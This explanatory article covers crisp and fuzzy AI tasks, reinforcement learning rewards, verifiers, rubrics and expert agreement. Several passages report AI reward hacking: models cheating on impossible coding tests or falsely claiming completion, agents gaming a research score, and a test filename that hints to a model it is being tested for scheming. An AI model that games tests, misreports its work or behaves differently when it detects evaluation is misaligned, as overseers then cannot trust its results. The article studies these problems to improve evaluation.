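# Fuzzy and crisp tasks in AI: specifying objectives, judging results and learning from sparse reward

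## What crisp and fuzzy tasks are

In artificial intelligence, a crisp task is one with clear evaluation criteria, where people can verify success and experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms this way, and gives proving a mathematical result as an example of a crisp task and drawing a conclusion about a research paper's implications as an example of a fuzzy one. The distinction matters because training and testing AI systems both require a way to tell good work from bad.

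### Judging a proof and judging an inference

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It gives four grounds for accepting the proof: the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several independent programs accept the proof.

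Each of these has a yes-or-no answer. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a table of such checks, posted on the day of release. All 175,187 modules compiled without an error, the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Checkers can have bugs too. Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in bugs found in the kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different programmers, because a bug in one is probably not in the others. Breitner went further and wrote a checker with a formal proof of its correctness. One of the four grounds still depends on people, because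 no program can confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory read the statement and agreed that it does.

Suppose a paper reports that a language model answered truthfully throughout a test of honesty, and a judge has to decide whether this implies that the model will be honest in other uses. The judge has the paper, some knowledge of similar models, and a sense of how far such results usually carry over. One expert may think the test is broad enough to support the conclusion, while another may suspect that the model has only learned how to behave on honesty tests. They can agree on every number in the paper and still disagree about what follows from it, and there is no answer key.

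*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI systems, has a rule of thumb that separates crisp tasks from fuzzy ones fairly well. Two experts read the task description, and each writes a program that checks answers. If the description is good enough, both programs will accept the same answers. Two experts could do this for a theorem in Lean. For the honesty paper, they might not be able to write checkers at all, and if they did, the checkers would probably disagree. The guide advises benchmark builders to reject tasks with subjective grading, such as a request to make a game more fun.

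Many tasks fall somewhere in between. Bowkis and colleagues class writing the code for an experiment as crisp, but a reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post by the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike, points out that it takes a lot of judgement to decide how to structure the code so that others can read it, what to plot and which patterns to mention. Bowkis and colleagues similarly note that automated red teaming, in which one AI system looks for situations that make another misbehave, requires someone to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript. People who call a long piece of work crisp are often describing only the part that somebody checks.

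### How a judgement becomes training

Reinforcement learning turns judgements into changes in a model. The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each thing the model might do next. For a language model, the policy takes a prompt and assigns probabilities to possible responses. Training then repeats a loop:

1. The policy makes one or more complete attempts at a task. Each attempt is a *rollout*.
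2. A person, a program or another model gives each rollout a number, the *reward*.
3. An algorithm updates the policy, making high-reward rollouts more probable and low-reward rollouts less so.

Training looks for the policy π that maximises the expected value of r(x, y), where x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response drawn from π(y | x), and r is the reward. Suppose the policy tries an algebra problem eight times and gets it right three times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.375. One common kind of update compares each attempt with that average, so it makes the three right answers more likely, with a weight of 0.625 each, and the five wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.375 each. The reward is the only information the algorithm has about what the trainer wanted, so if the reward is wrong, the policy learns the wrong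 behaviour just as efficiently.

Two sources of reward dominate the training of language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Developers first train the language model to imitate good responses that people have written. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. In one of the survey's examples, a person compared two responses to a question about who the president of South Africa is. One just named Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political offices change hands, and the person preferred this longer answer. The developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts which responses people would prefer, and its scores serve as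 the reward. Comparisons suit qualities such as tone or creativity, because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the reward comes from a *verifier*, a program or procedure that checks whether an output meets a stated criterion. The verifier might compare a final answer with a known solution, run tests on code, or check a proof with Lean. It can grade millions of attempts without anyone reading them. RLVR therefore suits crisp tasks and RLHF suits fuzzy ones, but the match is loose, since a developer could also collect human preferences about arithmetic.

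Both methods use a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for the objective someone cares about. A reward model is clearly a proxy because it predicts people's opinions. A verifier is one too, and it can be perfectly consistent and still check for the wrong thing. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) gives an example from LIBERO, a collection of tasks for robots. The instruction is to stack a bowl on the front bowl, but the grading program requires the back one. A manual review of every task in another collection, RoboDojo, found 20 whose criteria were stricter or looser than the instruction, or conflicted with it in some other way. The most common causes were rules missing from the instruction and hard numerical thresholds.

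*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people, or a training process, start to optimise it. In AI, this often takes the form of *reward hacking*, where a policy gets a high reward without achieving the intended objective. For example, a coding model might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. In RLHF, as Liu and colleagues explain, a policy can drift away from the model it started as and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, so developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with this drift.

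Crisp grading does not prevent models from cheating. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. An impossible task leaves a model no honest way to succeed, so these figures overstate how often the models would cheat in ordinary work. But Anthropic also saw reward hacking on a solvable research problem in 2026, when a group of AI agents it had set to improve a score gamed it, in some cases in ways its researchers had not anticipated.

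### Where the terms come from

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra used the word "fuzzy" for tasks with no adequate automatic training signal. She was arguing that researchers should practise alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) on models that could already outdo some humans at particular jobs. Her example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model of the time. The model had absorbed a lot about illness, but no simple program could score its advice, and training it on human ratings might never draw out all of that information. In the board game Go, by contrast, a computer can work out who has won, and that signal is enough to train a system whose moves top players might not even recognise as good.

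The pairing of "fuzzy" with "crisp" comes mostly from Leike, who published "Crisp and fuzzy tasks" in the newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in November 2024. He has also used the contrast in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, about "fuzzy tasks that might not have one crisp, correct answer". There he poses the problem of classifying answers as right or wrong when the truth exists but the trainer has only proxies for it. This is slightly different from having no correct answer, but "fuzzy" covers both. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute follow Leike in treating crisp and fuzzy as the ends of a spectrum.

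Other writers make nearly the same distinction in different terms. Anthropic separates "outcome-gradable" problems from "non-outcome-gradable" ones, which emphasizes whether there is a final result to measure. *benchmarking real work*, a post from May 2026, describes fuzzy tasks as hard to evaluate. It argues that benchmarks contain too few of them because builders prefer tasks they can grade automatically, which also make good training material. If so, benchmark scores overstate what models can do across real work. The post's direct evidence is thin, an anecdotal observation that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand.

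### Fuzzy tasks that people judge well, and ones they judge badly

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, yet it is very hard to write rules that identify buses from every angle and in all lighting. Bowkis and colleagues put this task in that group, although it fits their definition of fuzziness a little awkwardly because experts hardly ever disagree about buses. The task is fuzzy because it lacks an explicit criterion, and disagreement is better treated as a common symptom of fuzziness. A trainer can handle such a task by collecting people's answers and training a model on them. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same group, and they think models write well largely because human feedback on writing is a reliable signal.

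A *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. A trainer can reduce the effect of independent mistakes by asking more judges and taking the majority view, provided each judge is right more often than not. This doesn't work when the judges all share a mistaken assumption, because asking more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

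Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves were supposed to travel. 19th-century physicists widely accepted that it existed, without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A trainer who had polled physicists in 1880 would have found broad agreement and learned something false. Expert agreement therefore cannot show that a task is crisp unless there is also some way to verify the answer.

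According to Bowkis and colleagues, this group also includes deciding whether a body of evidence shows that an AI model is safe, partly because nobody can safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. How hard a task is to supervise also depends on who is judging. They propose experiments on tasks that a specialist can judge well and a layperson cannot, using the specialist's answer to check whether a method has helped the layperson.

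Whether a task is crisp or fuzzy does not determine how difficult it is to carry out. The Riemann hypothesis has been open for more than 160 years, even though the criterion for success has always been clear.

| Task | Clear criteria? | Human judgement of the result | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding two long numbers | Yes | Reliable | Low |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Reliable, with proof checkers | Extreme |
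| Saying whether a photograph contains a bus | No | Reliable | Low |
| Deciding whether the evidence shows that an AI model is safe | No | Systematically flawed | High |

*Sparse reward* is another distinct property. It means that nearly all attempts or steps get the same reward, usually zero, so the reward rarely distinguishes better from worse. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, suggests in a footnote that sparsity might be part of what makes a task fuzzy. But crisp tasks can have sparse reward too. If a policy makes eight attempts at a very hard theorem, Lean may well correctly reject all eight, which leaves the update no basis for favouring one attempt over another.

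## Working out why a task is hard to judge

People call tasks hard to judge for different reasons, and a fix for one may not help with another. Extra reviewers help if the reviewers are careless, but not if the result won't be known for ten years. Herbert Simon saw the same problem with the label "ill structured" in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He compared it to "UFO", which covers whatever flying objects are left after the rest have been explained. Such a label gives little idea of how to deal with the things it covers.

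Someone who has to judge a task, or train a model on it, can usually find the cause by asking four questions in order:

1. Is there a criterion that the people involved agree on? If not, they need to write one, or train a reward model on people's preferences.
2. Do experts reach the same verdicts when they apply the criterion separately? If not, they should go through the cases where they differ and tighten the wording. Averaging several judges takes care of some of the disagreement that remains.
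3. Are the experts right when they agree? If not, clearer wording and more judges won't help. The experts need assistance that exposes their mistakes, or the trainer has to use related tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over.
4. Is a reliable check too expensive, slow or dangerous to use routinely? An expensive check calls for a cheaper substitute, a slow one for an early measurement that predicts the result, and a dangerous one for indirect evidence.

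Suppose a laboratory wants a model to propose research ideas, and asks experts to accept or reject each one. The laboratory's staff may never have agreed on what makes an idea good. The experts may disagree, or they may all favour whatever is fashionable, and it could take years to learn which ideas were worth pursuing. A task like this is hard to judge for several reasons at once, and solving one problem may only reveal the next.

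*benchmarking real work* similarly divides fuzzy tasks, but into only two kinds. A task can be fuzzy because nobody is clear about the goal, or because the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether someone has achieved it. Resolving the first problem means deciding what one wants, while the second needs better evidence.

### Structure comes in degrees

Simon listed six marks of a well-structured problem. There is a definite criterion for testing a proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. It can also represent the possible moves between states, and any knowledge it might pick up along the way. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation correctly predicts what each action will do. Finally, all of this takes a practical amount of computation.

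Only the first mark is about judging solutions, so a problem can be crisp to judge and still lack structure in other ways. Simon's example is proving a theorem in formal logic. A mechanical proof checker satisfies the first mark, but the solver may need an idea from outside the original formulation, such as an analogy with the proof of another theorem. He therefore doubted that even theorem proving was well structured for every solver.

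Designing a house is a much fuzzier task. An architect who isn't copying a standard plan starts with no definite test of a good design and no complete list of materials or shapes. Drawings and models help, but they don't fully show how the building will turn out. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and the surface of the Seagram Building changed colour in New York's air.

Simon concluded that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Most problems people face are ill-structured, and they become well structured as someone prepares them for a solver. The first diagnostic question, "is there a criterion?", therefore rarely has a plain yes or no answer. It is more useful to ask how much of the criterion someone has already written and what they left out.

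He also argued that a problem's structure depends on the solver's power. A recent example from judging AI is *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026), which describes giving 12 models released over three years the same task, reproducing a piece of research. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade. The task would have looked unverifiable at that time, although it did not change.

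### Measuring agreement

Suppose the laboratory's criterion is to accept an idea if it will probably work when someone tries it. Two experts separately judge the same 100 ideas. Each accepts 60, and they give the same verdict on 70. Two people who accepted 60% of the ideas at random, without reading them, would also often agree. They would both accept an idea with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both reject it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they would agree 52% of the time by chance.

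*Cohen's kappa*, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. These experts' kappa is a little over a third. They both accepted 45 ideas and both rejected 25, and each accepted 15 that the other rejected. Those 30 disputed ideas are the ones to discuss. If the experts turn out to mean different things by "work", a clearer criterion should help. If they mean the same thing but guess differently, the laboratory needs more judges or better information about the ideas.

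Kappa can be low even when experts agree on almost everything, if nearly all their verdicts are the same. If two experts each accepted 95 of 100 ideas and agreed on 92, chance agreement would be 0.905 and kappa only about 0.16. The sample would contain too few rejections to show whether the experts can tell bad ideas from good ones, so it makes sense to report the raw counts along with kappa.

Disagreement limits how accurate the experts can be on average. If each idea either works or doesn't, one of the two experts must be wrong about each of the 30 disputed ideas. Together they made at least 30 errors in 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%.

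Agreement between experts does not guarantee that their judgments are accurate. Imagine that two experts accept the same 60 of 100 ideas, for a kappa of 1, and the laboratory then tries all 100. Thirty of the accepted ideas work, and so do 20 of the 40 rejected ones. Half of each group works, so the verdicts did not help predict which ideas would work. Perhaps both experts liked well-written proposals. Kappa cannot show that the verdicts were poor predictions, because it is calculated only from the verdicts and not from how the ideas turned out.

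### Finding out whether the experts are right

To test the experts, the laboratory needs some answers from outside the panel. It could ask them to judge old ideas without showing them the known results, or plant mistakes in some proposals and count how many the experts catch. These tests are reliable only if the old ideas and planted mistakes resemble those the experts will see in new proposals.

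Some fields give people much better ways to check their judgments than others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, divides research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they can use a metric, such as how well a language model predicts internet text. In what he calls normal science, researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments and mathematics expose many of their mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people have to rely on thought and argument because they never get to see the right answer.

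Carlsmith considers the human record fairly strong in normal science and weak in conceptual research, where disagreements persist. He classifies research by the evidence available, not by how abstract the subject is. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it made predictions that physicists could test, so it would count as normal science. That category is rather broad. Bowkis and colleagues note that repeated testing has corrected errors well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify with confidence.

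When experts are unreliable and no test is expected, one remedy is *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that help people judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. For example, AI systems might help divide a review into smaller questions and answer some of them. Carlsmith warns that this may not help much with the hardest material. A huge team of ordinary crowdworkers would probably struggle to evaluate new work in string theory, no matter how they divided the review.

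He also distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader who cannot check a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and whether they were trying to get it right. For an AI system, the equivalent is to study how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can judge to tasks they cannot. People often rely on this kind of evidence with colleagues, but it is harder to get for AI, because a reviewer usually has less reason to trust that an AI system is making an honest attempt.

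### When a good check costs too much

*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) sorts tasks by whether verification is subjective, relatively easy and cheap, or hard and expensive, and sets the subjective ones aside. Grouping "hard" with "expensive" hides a practical difference. Money can buy a check that is expensive but reliable, but spending more doesn't help when the experts judging the result are mistaken.

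The AI researcher Jason Wei shows in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are much harder to check than others. A sudoku takes a while to solve but almost no time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years.

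Work done in advance can make checking easier. With an answer key, a grader can mark a competition maths problem immediately, and with good test cases, a programmer doesn't have to read every line of a solution. Preparation helps only a little with some tasks, such as naming a Dutch soccer player. A grader can use a list of famous players to confirm many answers, but still has to look up any name that isn't on it.

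For tasks that still need human graders, *benchmarking real work* suggests that grading a task over its lifetime should take about as much total effort as having a person do it once. If each grade takes 5% of that effort, the task can be graded about 20 times. Most of the grading effort goes into borderline attempts, since clear failures are quick to spot. The post proposes collecting tasks from engineers' ordinary work and having the same engineers grade an AI's attempts soon afterwards, because someone who has just solved a problem can judge another solution much faster than someone new to the problem.

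Time alone makes some judgements easier. Six months after someone writes a strategy memo, several of its predictions will have come true or failed, and a reviewer can use those outcomes to assess the memo's reasoning.

### Verifier's law

Wei concludes from his examples that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this *verifier's law*, and adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable, and most of them correspond to one of the diagnostic questions.

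| Wei's property | Meaning | Related question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what good solutions are | Is there a criterion, and do experts agree? |
| Fast to verify | Checking a solution takes a few seconds | Is checking slow? |
| Scalable to verify | A system can check many solutions at once | Is checking expensive? |
| Low noise | The check tracks the quality of the solution closely | Are the judges right? |
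| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | None, since correct verdicts may still be all the same |

Wei argues that the law holds because these properties let a neural network take many training steps, each with a lot of information. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size. A program can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon gets a slightly better score.

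"Objective truth" is an odd name for universal agreement, since everyone can agree on something false. Low noise rules this out, and is the hardest of the five properties to confirm when expert opinion is the only measure of quality.

Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he says himself, a benchmark that lacked the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare with. Evidence from outside the standard benchmarks is more helpful. Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems can often complete very large software projects that are easy and cheap to check. He describes performance as extremely high specifically on those that need no new ideas, which suggests that ease of checking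 is not the only thing that matters.

### Is checking usually easier than solving?

How much we can expect from the law depends on how much useful work is easy to check. Many people expect checking to be easier than solving in general, partly because of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P ≠ NP means that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture is true.

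The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that this supports a much weaker claim. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture doesn't apply to other problems. As a counterexample from outside NP, he points out that it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

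Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a person delegating work does not have to accept every program. They can ask for one that obviously stops and send back anything they can't follow. People successfully delegate everyday work much like this. Seeing that a piece of software is useful is easier than writing it, and reviewing a paper takes less work than producing one.

Wentworth thinks these examples make reviewing look more effective than it is. Reviewing a paper is easy because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every mistake. In his view, the properties that are easy to check usually leave out some that matter. A buyer can tell at once that a chair is comfortable, but may notice only much later that their neck is sore, and may then need some thought to trace the soreness to how the chair, desk and screen are arranged.

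Christiano suggests having somebody else look for the flaw. Showing that a program has no security hole is very hard, but once someone points out a specific hole, it is usually easy to confirm, if necessary by attacking the program. He looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. This is a good argument for using AI systems as critics, but when the critics find nothing, the person in charge still doesn't know whether the work is sound or they all missed the same flaw.

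Training makes such flaws more likely to get through. Suppose 100 outputs are flawed, 80 in obvious ways and 20 in subtle ways, and a reviewer catches 95% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. Four obvious flaws and 18 subtle ones remain, so the subtle share rises from a fifth to about four fifths. If a trainer rewards the outputs that pass, the policy learns to produce more like them, even without any intent to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen in AI-generated research, with errors concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

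Experiments give mixed evidence on whether language models are better at checking answers than at generating them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used one model, GPT-4o, to check answers from weaker and stronger models on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. Checking helped most when the answers came from weak to medium-strength models, probably because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study by West and colleagues of cases in which models were better at generating than at checking. It also cites Song and colleagues, who found that models were no better at checking than at generating on one set of factual questions, but it argues that checking does have an advantage for factual knowledge more generally.

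The objection doesn't refute verifier's law, which concerns only tasks that are easy to verify, but it does undermine the expectation that most important work will turn out to be easy to verify. In practice, a trainer has to consider how hard each property of a result is to check. It is easy to check whether a program gives the right output on 50 test cases, but much harder to check whether it is secure, and it may take a year to find out whether other engineers can maintain it easily.

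### Fuzzy choices inside crisp tasks

A long task is hard to diagnose because one verdict at the end covers hundreds of decisions. Simon saw this in chess. Choosing a single move can be a well-structured problem if the player has a formula for scoring positions, but over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing the situation, so the player has to keep redefining the problem.

Research code raises a similar difficulty. Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, pointed out in a comment on *Alignment is not solved* how many judgement calls go into it. Tests can confirm that the code calculates an average correctly, but not that it was the right average to plot.

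Pfau worries that such choices occur throughout the work, so a reviewer can't isolate them, and checking them all would take too much effort. Science normally copes with bad judgement because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake.

Leike agreed that there are many of them but said that most arguably don't matter much. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice repeated errors and change the model's instructions. In the post itself, he writes that decisions based on research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time.

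Leike is probably right about most of the choices, since few conclusions depend on the layout of a plot or the name of a variable. But the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance, and the many harmless choices make the harmful ones harder to find. If 99% of a project's 500 small choices are harmless, the other five could still spoil the result, and the reviewer doesn't know which five they are. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a choice that looks trivial. An AI agent writes a test for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of a hidden objective, and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the name, it has a strong hint that it is being tested, and its good behaviour is then weak evidence that it isn't scheming, even if the code runs perfectly.

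Reviewers can find some of the choices that matter by changing them. For example, they might ask a second programmer to analyse the same data without seeing the first analysis, then compare the conclusions. If a result disappears when the second programmer includes every run and not just the ones that finished, deciding which runs to include is a fuzzy task that needs its own criterion. If a model did the first analysis, a second copy of it would be less useful than a programmer, since it might well leave out the same runs.

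## Turning an objective into tests and rubrics

After people decide what they want from a task, they have to write it in a form that a program or a model can apply to thousands of attempts. They write a verifier if a program can check the result, and can write a *rubric* if checking takes judgement. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that are judged separately and combined into a score. Either one needs testing before anyone uses it to train a model.

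### Writing a verifier and testing it

Suppose a trainer wants an agent to sort a customer list in a spreadsheet by the date of each customer's last order, newest first. The trainer first decides what must be true of the finished list: the dates run from newest to oldest, every customer still has the right date, and no customer is missing. The trainer then finds where the computer stores the result, which is the saved file here but might be a database or an application's settings for another task. The verifier checks each requirement there.

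*UI-Mate* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on an agent that operates a computer through its screen, gives a simple first test for a verifier. Let E₀ be the state of the computer before the agent starts, and E* a reference state in which the task is complete. The verifier R must satisfy

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1.

The first condition catches tasks that need no work, such as sorting a list that is already in order, where an agent could do nothing and receive the full reward. The second catches a verifier that checks the wrong file or requires something the reference solution doesn't contain.

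A verifier can meet both conditions and still pass work that doesn't follow the instruction, because the conditions fix its score for only two states of the computer, and an agent can reach thousands of others. Suppose the verifier checks only whether the date column runs from newest to oldest. The unsorted list scores 0 and the properly sorted list scores 1. But an agent also scores 1 if it sorts the date column alone and leaves the names where they were, which gives most customers somebody else's date.

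Tencent's team tries to prevent such mistakes by having one AI system build the task and its reference solution, and another write the verifier from the instruction without seeing how the first produced the solution. Both systems can still overlook the same thing, so the team adds two kinds of probe. A *hard negative* is a plausible wrong result made by altering a correct one, such as the list with scrambled dates, and the verifier should reject it. An *alternative positive* is a correct result that differs from the reference, and the verifier should accept it. For example, if two customers ordered on the same day, either can be listed first, but a verifier that compares the file with the reference cell by cell would wrongly reject the sequence that differs from the reference.

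The team also looks at real attempts, because an application may store a correct result in a form nobody expected. A fault may be in the verifier, the starting files, the reference solution or the instruction itself. After any repair, the task has to pass the two-state rule and both kinds of probe again before it enters training.

Probing a verifier with a small sample of wrong results can miss rare loopholes. If the verifier correctly rejects 60 wrong results chosen at random, the trainer can be about 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 5% of wrong results of that kind. But much lower error rates can still matter in training. If the policy makes 16 attempts at each of 20,000 tasks, and one in 1,000 of those 320,000 attempts gets an undeserved pass, the trainer gives 320 undeserved rewards. Each reward makes the policy more likely to repeat the behavior that earned it, so a loophole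 that was rare during testing can be common by the end of training.

### Scoring with a rubric

The term "rubric" comes from education, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, explain in a survey of rubrics for language models. They expect the criteria to be explicit, organised, separate from one another, and clear enough that different judges can check them independently. Scoring a response takes four steps:

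1. **Draft the criteria.** An expert, or a model working from an expert's answer, lists what a good response to the prompt contains and which mistakes it must avoid.
2. **Weight them.** The most important criteria get the largest numbers.
3. **Judge each one.** A model reads the prompt, the response and a criterion, and decides whether the response meets it.
4. **Combine the results.** A program adds the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight.

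If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, then

score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

Dividing by the total puts prompts with long and short rubrics on the same scale. An ordinary verifier is a rubric with a single criterion that a program checks.

Here is a rubric for summarising a clinical trial of a heart drug, with the verdicts on two summaries.

| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
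| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States the main result: heart attacks fell from 4% to 3% over two years | 5 | Met | Met |
| Says who took part and what the drug was compared with | 3 | Met | Met |
| Says how many people left the trial early | 2 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Summary A is accurate and leaves out one useful detail, so (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8 seems fair. Summary B contains the same facts but adds that the drug is safe for people with kidney disease, whom the trial excluded. That claim could hurt someone, but B also scores 0.8 because no criterion covers it. If the trainer adds a criterion with weight 5, "makes no claim that the trial does not support", A scores 13/15, or 0.87, and B scores 8/15, or 0.53. This fixes one gap, but a third summary could still meet all four criteria in a paragraph that no patient would understand.

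Even a criterion that is in the rubric may have too little weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but a doctor should start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. In the paper's weighted sum, the rubric's two essential criteria count for 1.0 each, its three important ones for 0.7 each, its optional one for 0.3 and its one "pitfall", a mistake to avoid, for 0.9, making a total of 5.3. A response that reasons correctly throughout but mistakenly adds a zero to the dose, recommending 1,500 instead of 150, fails only one essential criterion. Despite the tenfold overdose, it scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

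A weighted average always allows this kind of compensation. A trainer who doesn't want it can turn the most serious criteria into *gates*, which a response must pass before its other scores count.

### What makes a rubric useful for training

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics give a better reward than a judge's overall impression. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 20,000 prompts in either medicine or science. OpenAI models used reference answers to write a rubric for each prompt, with 7.5 criteria on average. Qwen wrote 16 responses per prompt for GPT-4o-mini to judge. In one version, GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion separately and a program combined the results using a formula. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. For comparison, it also scored responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

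The policy did best when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score. Its relative gain over the version trained without rubrics was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. The exam largely avoids this problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

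A second experiment helps to explain the improvement. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| The prompt and response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

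Most of the gain came from giving the judge a good reference answer to compare with. Turning that answer into a rubric added about four points, but a rubric written without a reference answer was hardly better than the reference answer alone.

The weights mattered little. In another set of runs, the full rubrics gave 37.2%. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, while removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2% and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Using one generic rubric for every prompt also worked poorly in the main experiments, so a trainer with limited time should probably look for missing criteria before adjusting the weights.

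*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the judge was wrong. It used a crisp task, following instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points", so that a program could supply the true answers. During training, the policy's reward was the share of items on a model-written checklist that another model judged it had met, and the policy never received the program's verdicts.

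The researchers first compared judging whole responses with judging one requirement at a time. A judge with 20 billion parameters passed 48% of the fully correct responses and 34% of the flawed ones when it assessed them whole, so its verdicts were nearly useless. When it assessed single requirements, it passed 87% of those the response met and 28% of those it didn't.

Averaging over several items also reduces the noise in the judge's score. If the judge's errors on K items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), so using five items instead of one lowers the limit from 0.25 to 0.05. But averaging also gives partial credit, so a response that meets nine out of ten requirements gets 0.9 even if the tenth was the one the user cared about.

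On IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, checklist training raised the policy's score from 73.9% to 84.2% with the 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with a judge of 120 billion. Training on the program's own verdicts gave 88.9%. Shorter runs separated the effect of the checklist from that of the judge:

| Source of the checklist | 20B judge | 120B judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy before training | 75.1% | 81.0% |
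| DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true list of requirements | 85.9% | 86.6% |

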